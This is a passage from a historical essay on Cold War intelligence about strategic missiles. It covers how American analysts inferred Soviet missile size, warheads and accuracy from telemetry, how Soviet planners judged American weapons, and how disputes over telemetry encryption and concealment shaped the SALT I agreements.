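An error in the sloshing measurement would be more serious. The diameter varies with the square of the time between waves, and the volume of a tank of known proportions varies with the cube of its diameter. An analyst who measured the time as 5 percent too long would therefore overestimate every weight in the table by about a third. The error would not change the ratio of 0.4, so the analyst could not detect it from that ratio.

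Vibrations also gave analysts rougher clues. In a missile with one tank above the other, a long pipe carries liquid from the upper tank through or around the lower one. The pipe's vibration appears in the pressure readings at the pump inlets, and a longer pipe vibrates more slowly. Analysts could therefore estimate the pipe's length, and with it the length of the lower tank, by comparison with missiles they knew. The whole missile also vibrates, at a frequency that jumps when the nose cone separates. Brandwein said that analysts had so far learned very little from the whole missile's vibration, because a real missile is much more complicated than a hollow tube.

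### The SS-8: Large or small?

Telemetry analysts had spent most of the previous three years arguing about the size of one missile. On 9 April 1961, two months after the first test of the SS-7, the Soviet Union launched another new ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-8. One group of analysts, supported mainly by the Air Force, thought it was enormous. The Soviets already had a large missile in the SS-6, their first ICBM, and a smaller one in the SS-7, so these analysts reasoned that a third must be meant for very heavy bombs. In late 1961, Soviet leaders boasted of rockets that could deliver explosive power equal to 100 million tons of TNT.

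Air Force contractors combined a brief optical record of one reentry with telemetry from the same descent and calculated that the nose cone weighed about 11 tonnes. They assumed a cone with a rounded tip, and other contractors objected that the calculation would fail if the nose cone had a more complex shape, as many American ones did.

The evidence for a small missile was also indirect. Telemetry from the SS-8's second stage closely resembled that of another Soviet upper stage, whose engine had an estimated thrust of about 29 tonnes, far too little for an 11-tonne payload. Some launches were only three to six days apart, which seemed too close together for a giant rocket.

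Analysts also estimated an engine's thrust from how long it took to shut down. Data from many American engines and a few Soviet ones showed that bigger engines generally took longer, from 0.09 seconds for a thrust of 7 tonnes to 0.54 seconds for 680 tonnes. The SS-8's second-stage engine always took between 0.16 and 0.18 seconds, which suggested a thrust of 20 to 45 tonnes. Analysts who thought the missile was big replied that no law of physics linked thrust to shutdown time, which depended on the valves. They cited tests of an American Atlas engine that stopped in a fraction of its usual time after engineers changed its valve. The objection was sound, and it weakened the argument for a small missile, but it gave no reason to think that the SS-8 was big.

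In early 1963, the agencies told policymakers that the SS-8 either weighed about 73 tonnes and carried a 1.6-tonne warhead, or weighed about 300 tonnes and carried a 7.9-tonne warhead. Both estimates were based on the same telemetry. Brandwein says there was too little data to support more than tentative conclusions, and even those depended on assumptions that nobody could check.

That summer, six outside scientists studied the evidence for a week and concluded that the missile was probably small. The agencies adopted that view in October, although the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency still held that a nose cone of 4.5 tonnes or a little more was possible. The argument ended in November 1964, when the Soviet Union paraded a missile in Moscow that American analysts identified as the SS-8. They estimated that its reentry vehicle weighed between 1.4 and 1.8 tonnes.

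The scientists also examined the SS-7 and found that the evidence for its small size was not much better than the evidence on the SS-8. Nobody had disputed it because everyone had expected a small missile.

### The SS-6 on display

In 1967 the Soviet Union exhibited an SS-6 at the Paris Air Show, and American analysts could compare a decade of their work with the rocket itself. Their data had been unusually good. The Soviet Union had used the SS-6 for most of its space launches, and the analysts had telemetry from the ICBM version from well before liftoff until impact. Even so, Wonus wrote in *The Case of the SS-6* that their assessment was "disappointingly wide of the mark".

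One of their mistakes came from assuming that a missile's two tanks are equally wide. In the sustainer, the rocket's central stage, the fuel and oxidizer levels had fallen at about the same rate, so analysts concluded that the engine burned equal volumes of each. From that they inferred that it burned an amine, a nitrogen-based fuel, with liquid oxygen. In Paris they saw that the lower tank was narrower than the upper one, to make room for the four boosters around it. The true ratio was about 1.6 to 1 by volume, which fits kerosene and liquid oxygen, the combination the Soviet Union had announced. If both tanks were straight cylinders, a lower tank about a fifth narrower than the upper would be enough to cause the error.

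Analysts made a separate mistake about the boosters' engines. American designers gave first-stage engines different nozzles from upper-stage engines because first-stage engines work in denser air. Analysts assumed that Soviet designers did the same, so they lowered their estimate of the boosters' specific impulse. But the Soviet rocket used nearly the same engine throughout, as the intercepted engine readings had indicated. The wrong specific impulse led to wrong figures for weight and thrust, which analysts made worse by assuming that Soviet tanks and frames weighed about as much as American ones.

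Brandwein had warned in 1964 that "an erroneous conclusion will propagate errors", but in this case the errors did not affect every estimate. The analysts correctly estimated the payload, the most important figure. They had calibrated the sustainer's accelerometer with telemetry from the launch pad, so they could work out the sustainer's specific impulse directly, without knowing which fuel it burned. They were also right about the oxidizer, the number of engines and the arrangement of the tanks.

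Wonus concluded that the data had been adequate and that the mistakes resulted almost entirely from poor judgment, above all from assuming that Soviet engineers designed rockets as Americans did. His evidence supports most of that, though he was judging in hindsight. Missing data did contribute to one mistake, the failure to realize that each SS-6 engine had several combustion chambers. Soviet engineers usually monitored the chambers separately only on early test flights, and the United States had not intercepted telemetry from the powered part of those flights. Wonus advised analysts to base their assumptions on earlier Soviet designs, and hardly ever on American ones.

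### Why guidance was harder to read

Engines and tanks obey simple physical laws, and analysts could check one reading against another. Telemetry gave them much less evidence about guidance. It showed the small steering engines adjusting the missile's final speed, but not whether that speed was correct. If an instrument in the guidance system reads slightly high, the missile will shut down its engines slightly early, and its own record of the shutdown will look normal.

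The errors that matter are also very small. On the test route from Tyuratam to Kamchatka, a missile must reach roughly 6,400 meters per second by burnout, and an error of 1 meter per second moves its point of impact by about 3 km. Calibrating an acceleration trace to within 1 percent would give an analyst an excellent basis for estimating thrust and weight, but over a burn that added 3.4 km per second, a 1 percent error amounts to 34 meters per second, or about 100 km on the ground.

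A *National Intelligence Estimate* written between 1958 and 1960, which the State Department later published, forecast that Soviet ICBMs might be accurate to about 1 nautical mile (1.85 km) by 1965 to 1970, and called the uncertainty in such forecasts "very great". Its estimate of the missiles' reliability was based on the little intelligence available, the general state of the technology and comparisons with American missiles. In the 1970s, when the agencies argued over whether Soviet warheads could destroy American silos, they needed to know accuracy to within a few hundred meters.

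## The 1960s to the 1980s: How the Soviet Union judged American weapons

Soviet analysts asked the same questions about American missiles, but they could look up many of the answers. Congress had to approve the money for every new missile, and its committees published much of the testimony they heard. Each year the secretary of defense sent Congress a report that listed the numbers of American missiles, bombers and submarines, and trade magazines such as *Aviation Week* printed details of weapons still in development. The Soviet government published nothing comparable.

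American officials also explained in public what the weapons were for. General Andrian Danilevich supervised analysis at the Soviet General Staff for 25 years. He told an American interviewer in 1990 that the ideas of Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had been important to Soviet analysts because they were concrete. The interviewer noted that Danilevich clearly believed Soviet strategists had borrowed from McNamara in their thinking about nuclear forces.

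Danilevich was one of more than 20 Soviet officers, weapons designers and analysts who spoke to a Pentagon contractor's researchers as the Cold War ended. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compares their answers with American judgments of the time. The interviews also circulate as *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, under the name of OSD Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that paid for them. They are imperfect evidence, partly because many of the men disliked tape recorders, so some of the records are summaries the interviewer wrote from notes or memory. The men were also describing decisions 10 or 20 years old, and they had reason to present their own side as defensive.

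### Listening at sea and from orbit

The United States tested its long-range missiles over the ocean and announced the launch dates well in advance. *Snooping on Radars* (Hendrickx, 2005), a history of Soviet signals satellites, describes how Soviet ships, often disguised as trawlers, regularly waited off Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California to record the missiles' telemetry.

Radars on Soviet territory could not follow these flights because the missiles stayed below their horizon throughout. Missiles from Vandenberg usually flew to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands more than 4,000 km from the nearest Soviet shore. But a ship near the launch site could receive a missile's radio signals almost from liftoff. By the formula for ground stations, a ship 50 km from the launch pad can receive them once the missile has climbed about 200 meters, while an American station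 1,000 km from Tyuratam can't receive a missile's signals until it has climbed nearly 80 km.

The Soviet Union also had a large listening station at Lourdes in Cuba, which opened in 1964. It intercepted telephone and data traffic sent between American microwave towers or down from communications satellites. Hendrickx does not list telemetry among its targets. But by the same formula, a missile launched from Cape Canaveral, about 640 km away, would have come into range of Lourdes at a height of 32 km.

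Soviet signals satellites concentrated on radars. Their operators wanted to know the location and range of American and allied radars and how they worked, so that Soviet forces could jam, avoid or destroy them. The first dedicated series, Tselina, began flying in the late 1960s. Its satellites flew in low orbits and passed over any one place too quickly to have much chance of catching a missile test. Hendrickx thinks they very probably never collected telemetry, since the ships already did. According to people who worked on Tselina and American intelligence sources, the satellites had trouble locating mobile radars, and some of their data arrived garbled. People had to do much of the processing by hand because they lacked powerful computers.

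Soviet analysts therefore had good access to American missile signals, and they could compare a recording with published figures for that missile's size and engines. Brandwein's colleagues had spent years trying to deduce such figures for Soviet missiles.

### Spies and false leads

The Soviet Union also recruited spies inside the American armed forces. The most damaging was probably John Walker, a Navy communications specialist. He and the ring he recruited sold keys for American naval cipher machines to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985.

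But secret reports did not always help. Danilevich recalled being told that the United States was developing silos that could withstand 1,000 kilograms per square centimeter of pressure, about 14,000 pounds per square inch. American engineers did study "superhard" silos, but the United States never deployed missiles in them. Danilevich also mentioned American plans to base missiles in groups, probably the "Dense Pack" scheme of 1982, which the United States dropped. "You confused us terribly," he said, because the General Staff had to investigate every such report.

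Part of the problem was that Americans debated weapons before building them. A Soviet analyst could read about several rival designs but could not tell which one Congress would fund. American strategists also announced new ideas about nuclear war before they had the weapons or control systems to carry them out. Danilevich said this baffled the General Staff, which would denounce the ideas and then start looking for its own version.

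Some of the misleading material came from the United States government. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, cites an FBI warning about double agents, who pretended to spy for the Soviet side while working for the United States. American agencies had given them documents about current or proposed weapons to keep the agents credible, and the FBI noted that a reader could take some of the documents as signs that the United States intended to strike first.

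### What the planners concluded

Soviet planners thought American weapons were better than their own and that the gap was growing. Danilevich listed the American advantages as the accuracy and survivability of missiles, the systems for controlling nuclear forces, and the missile submarines. He said the arrival of American MIRVs in the early 1970s was extremely unsettling.

But his analysts had trouble turning that belief into an estimate. The General Staff compared the two sides using the "correlation of forces", a broad measure of relative strength. Danilevich said that Soviet analysts "never did understand very well" how accuracy, reliability and control affected it. He thought that weapon counts were only half of the comparison, and that a side with ten times as many weapons could still be behind. Even so, the Soviet Union at first responded mainly by building more missiles.

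In 1972 the General Staff showed the Soviet leaders a computer model of an American first strike that used 70 percent of American strategic weapons. In the model, the strike killed 80 million Soviet people, destroyed 85 percent of Soviet industry, and reduced the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. The exercise included real launches of missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich, who was standing nearby, remembered that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, turned pale when he had to press the button and asked the defense minister several times whether it was really only an exercise.

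The leadership thought the study so bad for morale that it never published Danilevich's summary. In later studies, analysts inserted coefficients that reduced the estimated damage. They assumed, for example, that a certain share of American warheads would fail or miss, and that fewer would explode at ground level, where they produce the most fallout. By Danilevich's account, these adjustments were meant to make the results more bearable, and their influence lasted into the 1980s.

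Other Soviet estimates erred in the opposite direction. Around 1971 Sergei Blagovolin, a young analyst just out of university, worked on a study of what American industry could produce in a war. It concluded that within a few months of mobilizing, the United States could be building 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. American factories had built fewer than 30,000 tanks in 1943, their peak wartime year. American analysts had made much the same mistake about Soviet bombers in the 1950s. Blagovolin said that Soviet officials used the estimate through the 1970s and 1980s to justify their own weapons programs. In the 1980s he helped to reassess the study, and the reviewers concluded that the Soviet Union had harmed its own economy by preparing to match this imaginary output.

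### The fear of a first strike

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that virtually all the Soviet interviewees had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. One reason was that, in satellite photographs, American missile silos seemed to have rather thin covers and to stand close to one another and to their launch control centers. A missile that cannot survive an attack is useful mainly to the side that fires first, so the Soviet high command decided that the American missile fields "were first-strike weapons".

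The inference was weak because American submarines at sea could retaliate whatever happened to the silos, so the United States could leave its land-based missiles somewhat exposed without planning to strike first. But it was a natural inference for Soviet officers because it fit their own position. Danilevich said that early Soviet missiles took hours to fuel and fit with warheads, so they would probably have been destroyed before they could retaliate. The General Staff therefore planned to strike as late as possible but before the Americans did.

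American war plans also gave the Soviets some grounds for fear. Burr and Savranskaya point out that these plans consistently included an option to strike first if the United States had clear warning of a Soviet attack. Each side planned to act on signs that the other was about to attack, and each side's preparations could look like such a sign to the other.

The Soviet weapons program supports the interviewees' claim that they expected to be attacked. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on weapons to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Kataev's papers show that the Soviet Union spent heavily in the 1970s on strengthening silos and developing mobile launchers. Tests late in the decade revealed that radiation could disable the missiles' electronics, and a large program to protect them followed in the early 1980s. Podvig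 calculates that only about 300 of the roughly 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles could have been expected to survive an American first strike in 1979, and that the number fell afterward as American missiles became more accurate. Soviet officials therefore had good reason to fear American capabilities, although they were wrong about American intentions.

Signals intelligence did not answer that question either. General Gelii Batenin, who worked for the head of the General Staff's operations directorate, said that Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on the network NATO would use to authorize the use of its nuclear weapons. They believed they would recognize a real order, and would also see NATO troops fitting warheads to missiles. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed authorizing the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some American aircraft taxied out of their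 hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a surprise attack in those years. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a computer model called VRYAN that was supposed to measure the balance between the two sides and warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that attacking first might be justified. Its results could only be as good as the judgments officials fed into it.

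The Soviet veterans disagreed about how serious the danger had seemed. Batenin remembered no tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Danilevich also remembered great tension in 1983, but said that nobody in the General Staff had expected an imminent attack and that the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, dismissed a KGB defector's account of the crisis as self-serving. The generals and the KGB may have had different fears, since they shared few secrets with each other.

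Soviet alarm increased because of an overestimate of the Pershing II, a missile that the United States began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983. Its range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow, but according to the board, sources in the Soviet alliance credited it with 2,500 km, an accuracy of 30 meters and a warhead that could penetrate the ground. Such a missile could have destroyed the leaders' bunkers around Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. Range is normally one of the easier properties to measure, but tests show only a minimum, because a missile may fly farther with a lighter load or more fuel. The published American figure therefore could not reassure Soviet analysts if they feared hidden extra range.

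The board thought that, until the late 1970s, the openness of American society may have helped convince Soviet leaders that the United States could not attack by surprise. But openness revealed numbers and programs much better than intentions. Akhromeev said he had deeply distrusted the United States until he met his American counterparts in 1988, and that for years each side had misjudged the other's intentions.

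### When the United States hid its own telemetry

The United States also concealed some of its test data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it encrypted telemetry from some shorter-range missiles and one type of single-warhead ICBM, as well as data on the performance of a missile-defense radar. It also recovered reentry data in capsules, which keep data from foreign listeners just as encryption does. Both countries had therefore hidden test data by the time Soviet officials asked which channels the Americans needed.

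In 1972 the Air Force planned to encrypt much more of its missile telemetry. David Brandwein, the telemetry analyst who had explained in 1964 how to work out a missile's weight from its telemetry, by then ran the CIA center that studied foreign missiles. He heard that the Air Force's missile development organization meant to encrypt the telemetry of all American missile tests by 1974, and he asked for confirmation. The reply, which mentioned an Air Force regulation, seems to describe a somewhat narrower rule. From 1974, the Air Force would encrypt any telemetry that it would classify as secret after processing.

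On 28 July 1972 Brandwein passed the messages to Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology. In *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*, Brandwein (1972) wrote that he was "really worried" and wanted the Air Force to change its plans. His stated reason was that the American plan might violate the ABM Treaty, signed two months earlier, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means".

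His case was open to dispute, because the treaty limited defenses against missiles while the Air Force plan covered missile tests in general. He may also have feared, though he did not say so, that the Soviet Union would follow the American example and deprive his analysts of their main source.

Brandwein suggested that Duckett speak to John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, who had initiated the order. Duckett could also raise it at the Verification Panel, the White House committee on arms control, or ask a colleague to take it to the group that monitored the SALT agreements. The declassified file does not record what Duckett did or what the Air Force decided. The Federation of American Scientists' short list of encrypted American tests, published 12 years later, suggests that the Air Force never carried out the plan in full.

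## 1969 to 1974: The SS-9 warhead dispute and the first ban on concealment

On 23 August 1968 the Soviet Union tested an SS-9, its largest ICBM, with three reentry vehicles instead of the usual one. The Soviets had run six more such tests by 22 May 1969. American analysts had a good idea of where the warheads came down and how they had separated, but could not agree on whether the missile had aimed each one individually.

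The United States kept about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, most of its land-based force, in silos at least seven miles (11 km) apart, so that one explosion could not destroy two. The Soviet Union had deployed or begun building more than 230 SS-9s, the only Soviet missiles that the agencies thought powerful and accurate enough to attack silos. With one warhead apiece, they could attack fewer than a quarter of the Minutemen. With three MIRVs apiece, they could attack about 700. But if the three warheads fell in a cluster and could not be aimed separately, an arrangement known as an MRV (multiple reentry vehicle), each SS-9 could attack only one silo, and less effectively than with a single large warhead.

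### What the footprint showed

The early tests ended at Kura on Kamchatka. On 18 April 1969 an SS-9 flew on to the open Pacific, where four Soviet ships had formed a large rectangle to record it, with an American destroyer inside. Three days later the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird (1969), reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that the missile could carry its three warheads at least 4,700 nautical miles (8,700 km). If the range was nearer 5,000 nautical miles, it could reach five or six of the bases where the Air Force grouped its Minutemen, but not the big cities on the American coasts. This suggested that the missile was meant for silos, but only weakly, because a heavier load shortens any missile's range.

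The warheads also landed in a pattern, or footprint, with gaps about as wide as those between Minuteman silos. Small differences in speed can produce such a pattern. On the route to Kamchatka, one extra meter per second carries a warhead about 3 km farther. A missile can create these differences by releasing its warheads at different times while the stage carrying them is still accelerating. If the stage gains 2 meters per second every second, a warhead released two seconds after another travels 4 meters per second faster and lands about 12 km beyond it. A different interval gives a different spacing, so if Soviet engineers could vary the timing from one launch to the next, they could fit the footprint to different groups of silos without a bus that steered between releases.

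K. Wayne Smith's *SS-9 Tests* (1970) gave Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, extracts from the intelligence agencies' 1969 estimate. The agencies agreed that the release mechanism seemed more sophisticated than an MRV required, and that every warhead had followed an unguided ballistic path after release. To threaten a large part of the Minuteman force, Soviet engineers would have to vary the size and shape of the footprint and turn it in different directions. The seven tests had shown only "very slight variations", and the agencies disagreed on whether these were intentional or random.

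The intelligence chiefs of the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, thought separate aiming was the more plausible explanation. They pointed out that the SS-9 was the Soviet Union's most accurate ICBM and that its designers had clearly tried to lose as little accuracy as possible when they added warheads. They also argued that with only three warheads, each could be powerful enough to destroy a silo. They noted that the footprint matched the silo spacing, but conceded that the tests had not demonstrated the variations an attacker would need.

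The rival explanation was that the warheads were meant to get through American missile defenses. When Soviet engineers began the project, several years before the tests, the United States was developing an interceptor called Nike-Zeus, which had to physically destroy each incoming warhead. Three warheads would have been a good counter to it. By 1969 the planned American interceptor was Spartan, and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed that one Spartan could destroy all three. This weakened the explanation but did not refute it, since Soviet designers might not have understood how Spartan worked, or might have carried on with a weapon they had nearly finished. The DIA's own *Soviet Multiple Re-entry Vehicles* (1965) had also predicted that the Soviet Union would first build an unaimed "shotgun" weapon and only later aim the warheads individually.

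### The White House and the CIA

Nixon and Laird used the SS-9 to argue that Congress should approve Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect the Minuteman silos. Laird told Congress and the public that 420 SS-9s with three warheads each could probably destroy 95 percent of the Minuteman force. CIA's *Defense Department 'White Paper' on the Safeguard ABM System*, a critique in the agency's files, pointed out that this was Laird's own observation, which he had mixed with the intelligence agencies' findings without always marking the difference. His figure of 420 missiles was also 24 more than the highest official projection. In May, Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, warned that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1975 and that fewer than 100 American ICBMs might survive an attack, according to The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969).

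CIA analysts did not think the evidence showed a MIRV, and the president already distrusted them. According to the CIA's internal history of its director, Richard Helms, Nixon blamed the agency's missile-gap estimates for his defeat in the 1960 election. For about the first six weeks of his presidency, he had Helms leave National Security Council meetings after giving his briefing.

At a National Security Council meeting in June 1969, Nixon asked Helms whether the SS-9's triple warhead was a first-strike weapon, according to notes the State Department published as *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. "Oh, yes sir, it is," Helms replied. Nixon added that the Soviets did not need such a weapon against cities and were not stupid. He also complained that officials had used intelligence "to prove conclusions, rather than draw conclusions" and that the agencies' figures for 1965 to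 1968 had been 50 percent too low. The note-taker wrote that Nixon "laid line down hard to Helms".

Nixon soon made the footprint public. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported that he told a press conference the warheads happened to fall in "somewhat the precise area in which our Minuteman silos are located". Laird, his defense secretary, had said the Soviet Union could not yet launch MIRVs, so Nixon was hinting at more than Laird had claimed.

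*The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA*, a strongly worded retrospective from History News Network, argues that Nixon and Kissinger tried to make the CIA endorse a Soviet MIRV, and that Helms spent most of 1969 trying to persuade them there was none. Helms's answer in June does not fit that account neatly, though Nixon had asked him about a first strike, not about MIRVs, and may have made it hard to answer any other way. In their estimate that year, the agencies still wrote that they could not tell with confidence which kind of weapon the Soviets had.

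The agencies had expected further tests to settle the question, because a Soviet program to aim the warheads would have to practice different footprints. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger reported the eighth triple-warhead test in September 1969, and Nixon wrote beside the news that they had "better keep a close eye on this". By April 1970 there had been 17 tests, about as many as the Soviet Union usually needed to develop a missile. In the spring of 1972, officials preparing to defend a new arms agreement described the Soviet warheads as "MRVs not MIRVs" in the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*. They had some reason to play down the threat, but the deployment record supports their description. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Origin of MIRV* dates the first Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs to 1975, five years after the American ones.

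The CIA's doubts about the SS-9 were therefore justified. The armed services were more accurate about the size of the Soviet force. The main estimate in 1969 gave a minimum of about 1,300 ICBM launchers and no maximum, while the services and the DIA expected 1,500 to 1,800. By May 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,618 in service or under construction, although about 200 of them were old launchers that the agencies expected it to retire.

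### Why SALT I left MIRVs alone

The dispute complicated American preparations for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. A ban on MIRV tests would put the United States at a disadvantage if the Soviet Union had already finished its tests. Laird told the June meeting that Soviet officials considered all their tests successful, and that if they were right they had moved ahead. Wheeler opposed even a one-year pause because it would have stopped the American program. He also suggested that the Soviet Union could test MIRVs secretly on shorter-range missiles.

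A ban on MIRV tests was difficult to draft in any case, because a bus that maneuvers in space and releases several objects behaves much like a rocket placing several satellites in orbit. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969), American experts could not find a definition that would forbid MIRV tests and still allow the United States to operate its intelligence satellites.

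When the negotiators did discuss MIRVs, the United States proposed limiting testing and deployment, which it thought it could monitor. The Soviet Union wanted to limit production and deployment, but it refused the inspections that a limit on production would have required. In the end they set no limit on MIRVs.

### The ban on concealment

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. The Interim Agreement froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers at 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. It limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could count silos but could miss missiles stored in warehouses.

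Under both agreements, each side would use its own national technical means to check the other, and each promised not to interfere with the other's means, for example by blinding a satellite. Both agreements also banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", a provision Brandwein soon cited against the Air Force's encryption plan. The ban did not require either side to change its existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

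To prove a violation of the concealment rule, an accuser had to show that the other side's concealment was deliberate and made the agreement harder to verify. James E. Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, circulated a Defense Department paper on how this had worked in practice. In 1974 the United States noticed more Soviet concealment, including covers over submarine hulls under construction and activity at missile test ranges. It raised these cases early in 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum for such complaints. The Soviets replied that none of them violated the agreements and that American shipyards also covered their submarines. The Americans had already concluded that the concealment did not hinder verification, and they dropped the matter in April, when the concealment seemed to have stopped increasing.

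The Soviet Union also had a complaint, about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos. Crews had used shelters since 1962, and from 1972 they used eight of a new design while strengthening the silos. The Americans said the shelters protected curing concrete from the weather. The Soviet side replied that the shelters blocked its view of the silos, whatever their purpose. The commission had not resolved the complaint by 1976.

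Neither government wanted to define national technical means. The United States did not officially admit that it photographed the Soviet Union from space until October 1978, and it kept its listening satellites even more secret. A list of protected systems would have told Soviet engineers what to hide from, and any system missing from it might have lost its protection. The Soviet government had called spy satellites illegal in the early 1960s, before it relied on its own satellites, and it was no more willing to describe them.

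As a result, neither agreement mentioned telemetry. Neither stated that intercepting a missile's test signals counted as a national technical means, or that encrypting them counted as concealment. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reported that critics were calling Soviet encryption during tests of the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, a violation of the Interim Agreement. The charge was hard to sustain because the agreement limited launchers, which analysts could count in photographs without reading any telemetry.

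### The problem of the heavy missile

American negotiators had also tried to restrict the size of Soviet missiles. At the council meeting in June 1969, Laird's deputy, David Packard, had given a briefing that put the Soviet advantage in throw-weight at two to one, and Laird had predicted that throw-weight would "make big difference in long run". A large missile with one warhead could attack only one silo, but the same missile could later carry many MIRVs.

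The Interim Agreement therefore barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, such as the SS-9. But the Soviet delegation rejected every numerical definition of a heavy missile. The two sides agreed only not to enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. The Americans then issued a unilateral statement that they would treat as heavy any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one. The Soviet delegation made clear at the time that it disagreed.

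The largest light missile was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic meters. Early in 1975 the Soviet Union began to replace it with the SS-19, at about 100 cubic meters, an increase of 45 percent.

The silo rule was much looser than it sounded. Widening a silo by 15 percent increases its volume by 32 percent, and deepening it by 15 percent as well brings the total increase to 52 percent. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, insisted that the rule allowed the 15 percent increase in only one dimension, or divided between the two. Even on his reading, the rule limited the size of the silo but not of the missile, which could fill more of the space inside. American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos beyond the limit. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that was highly critical of Soviet conduct, quoted the analyst Colin Gray's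 conclusion that the SS-19 violated only a "unilateral American understanding".

When the United States raised the SS-19 in the commission, the Soviet side replied that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the negotiators had settled the question in 1972. American officials conceded that there was no violation, but announced that they would regard any missile larger than the SS-19, in volume or throw-weight, as heavy.

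Volume was also a poor guide to what a missile could deliver. The SS-19 had less than one and a half times the volume of the SS-11 but more than three times the throw-weight, 4.35 tonnes compared with 1.2, according to figures the Soviet Union declared in 1991. The Defense Department's official history says American planners in the mid-1970s worried about missiles that combined high throw-weight, MIRVs and better accuracy. It estimates that a couple hundred of them could have destroyed the American ICBM force in a surprise attack.

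By 1978 the SALT II negotiators had agreed to separate light from heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight. American analysts could not get either figure from photographs of silos. They estimated both largely from telemetry, so the negotiators also had to decide how much telemetry each side could encrypt.

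## 1974 to 1981: Soviet missile accuracy, Team B and the window of vulnerability

Throw-weight determined how many warheads a Soviet missile could carry, but whether those warheads could destroy Minuteman silos depended on how close they landed. According to Podvig, when the Soviet Union began to deploy ICBMs with MIRVs in the mid-1970s, American intelligence agencies agreed that the new missiles had a CEP no better than 0.25 nautical miles, or 470 m. Within a few years they estimated 220 to 280 m for the improved versions. An attack with two warheads per silo would have left more than half of the Minuteman force intact at a CEP of 470 m, but would have destroyed most of it at 250 m. American analysts had to choose between such figures without knowing where Soviet crews had aimed their test warheads.

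### Inferring accuracy without the aim point

The pattern of impacts shows how consistent a missile is, but not whether its shots are centered on the target. Suppose half the warheads in a test series land within 300 m of the center of the group. The CEP is 300 m if that center was the target, but about 400 m if a constant guidance error shifted every shot 300 m in the same direction. A foreign radar would record the same pattern in both cases.

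A typical Soviet test series also had only 17 missiles. If their impacts gave an estimated CEP of 400 m and the scatter was bell-shaped, the 90 percent confidence interval would run from about 330 to 500 m. Extra warheads on each missile narrow this range less than extra missiles would, because warheads on the same missile share any error in its guidance.

Analysts could use telemetry to look for the constant error. A guidance system measures acceleration with accelerometers, tracks direction with gyroscopes, and adds up the accelerations to find the missile's speed. If a radar measures the speed independently, the difference between the two figures is the error in the missile's instruments. But both measurements have to be extremely accurate, because a miss of 400 m at Kamchatka corresponds to an error of only about 0.13 meters per second, or one part in 50,000 of the missile's speed. The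 corrections a bus makes before each release are easier to observe and give some idea of how finely the system can steer.

The atmosphere adds further error. A blunt reentry vehicle slows down at high altitude and drifts with the wind, while a slender one keeps much more of its speed and has less time to drift. Radars and cameras near Kamchatka could record how fast the warheads fell, which made this part of the error easier to estimate.

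Analysts filled the remaining gaps with assumptions. In the early estimate that the State Department published, the agencies called their data on accuracy "far from exact". They derived a theoretical CEP of about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) for the first Soviet ICBMs from the state of the technology, American missiles and their beliefs about Soviet gyroscopes and accelerometers. By the 1970s analysts had far better test data, but they still had to judge Soviet instruments from a distance.

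Analysts also had to extrapolate from shorter test flights. Flights to Kamchatka covered about 6,300 km, but Soviet missiles would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 km to reach the American missile fields. A small error in speed or direction usually produces a larger miss over a longer flight.

### Teller and Foster's complaint

On 4 December 1975 Howard Stoertz, the intelligence officer responsible for estimates of Soviet strategic weapons, briefed the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. Two members interrupted him when he reached ICBM accuracy, and he never finished his prepared text. They were Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, and John Foster, the Pentagon's former research chief, according to the CIA's notes of the meeting, which are reproduced in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*.

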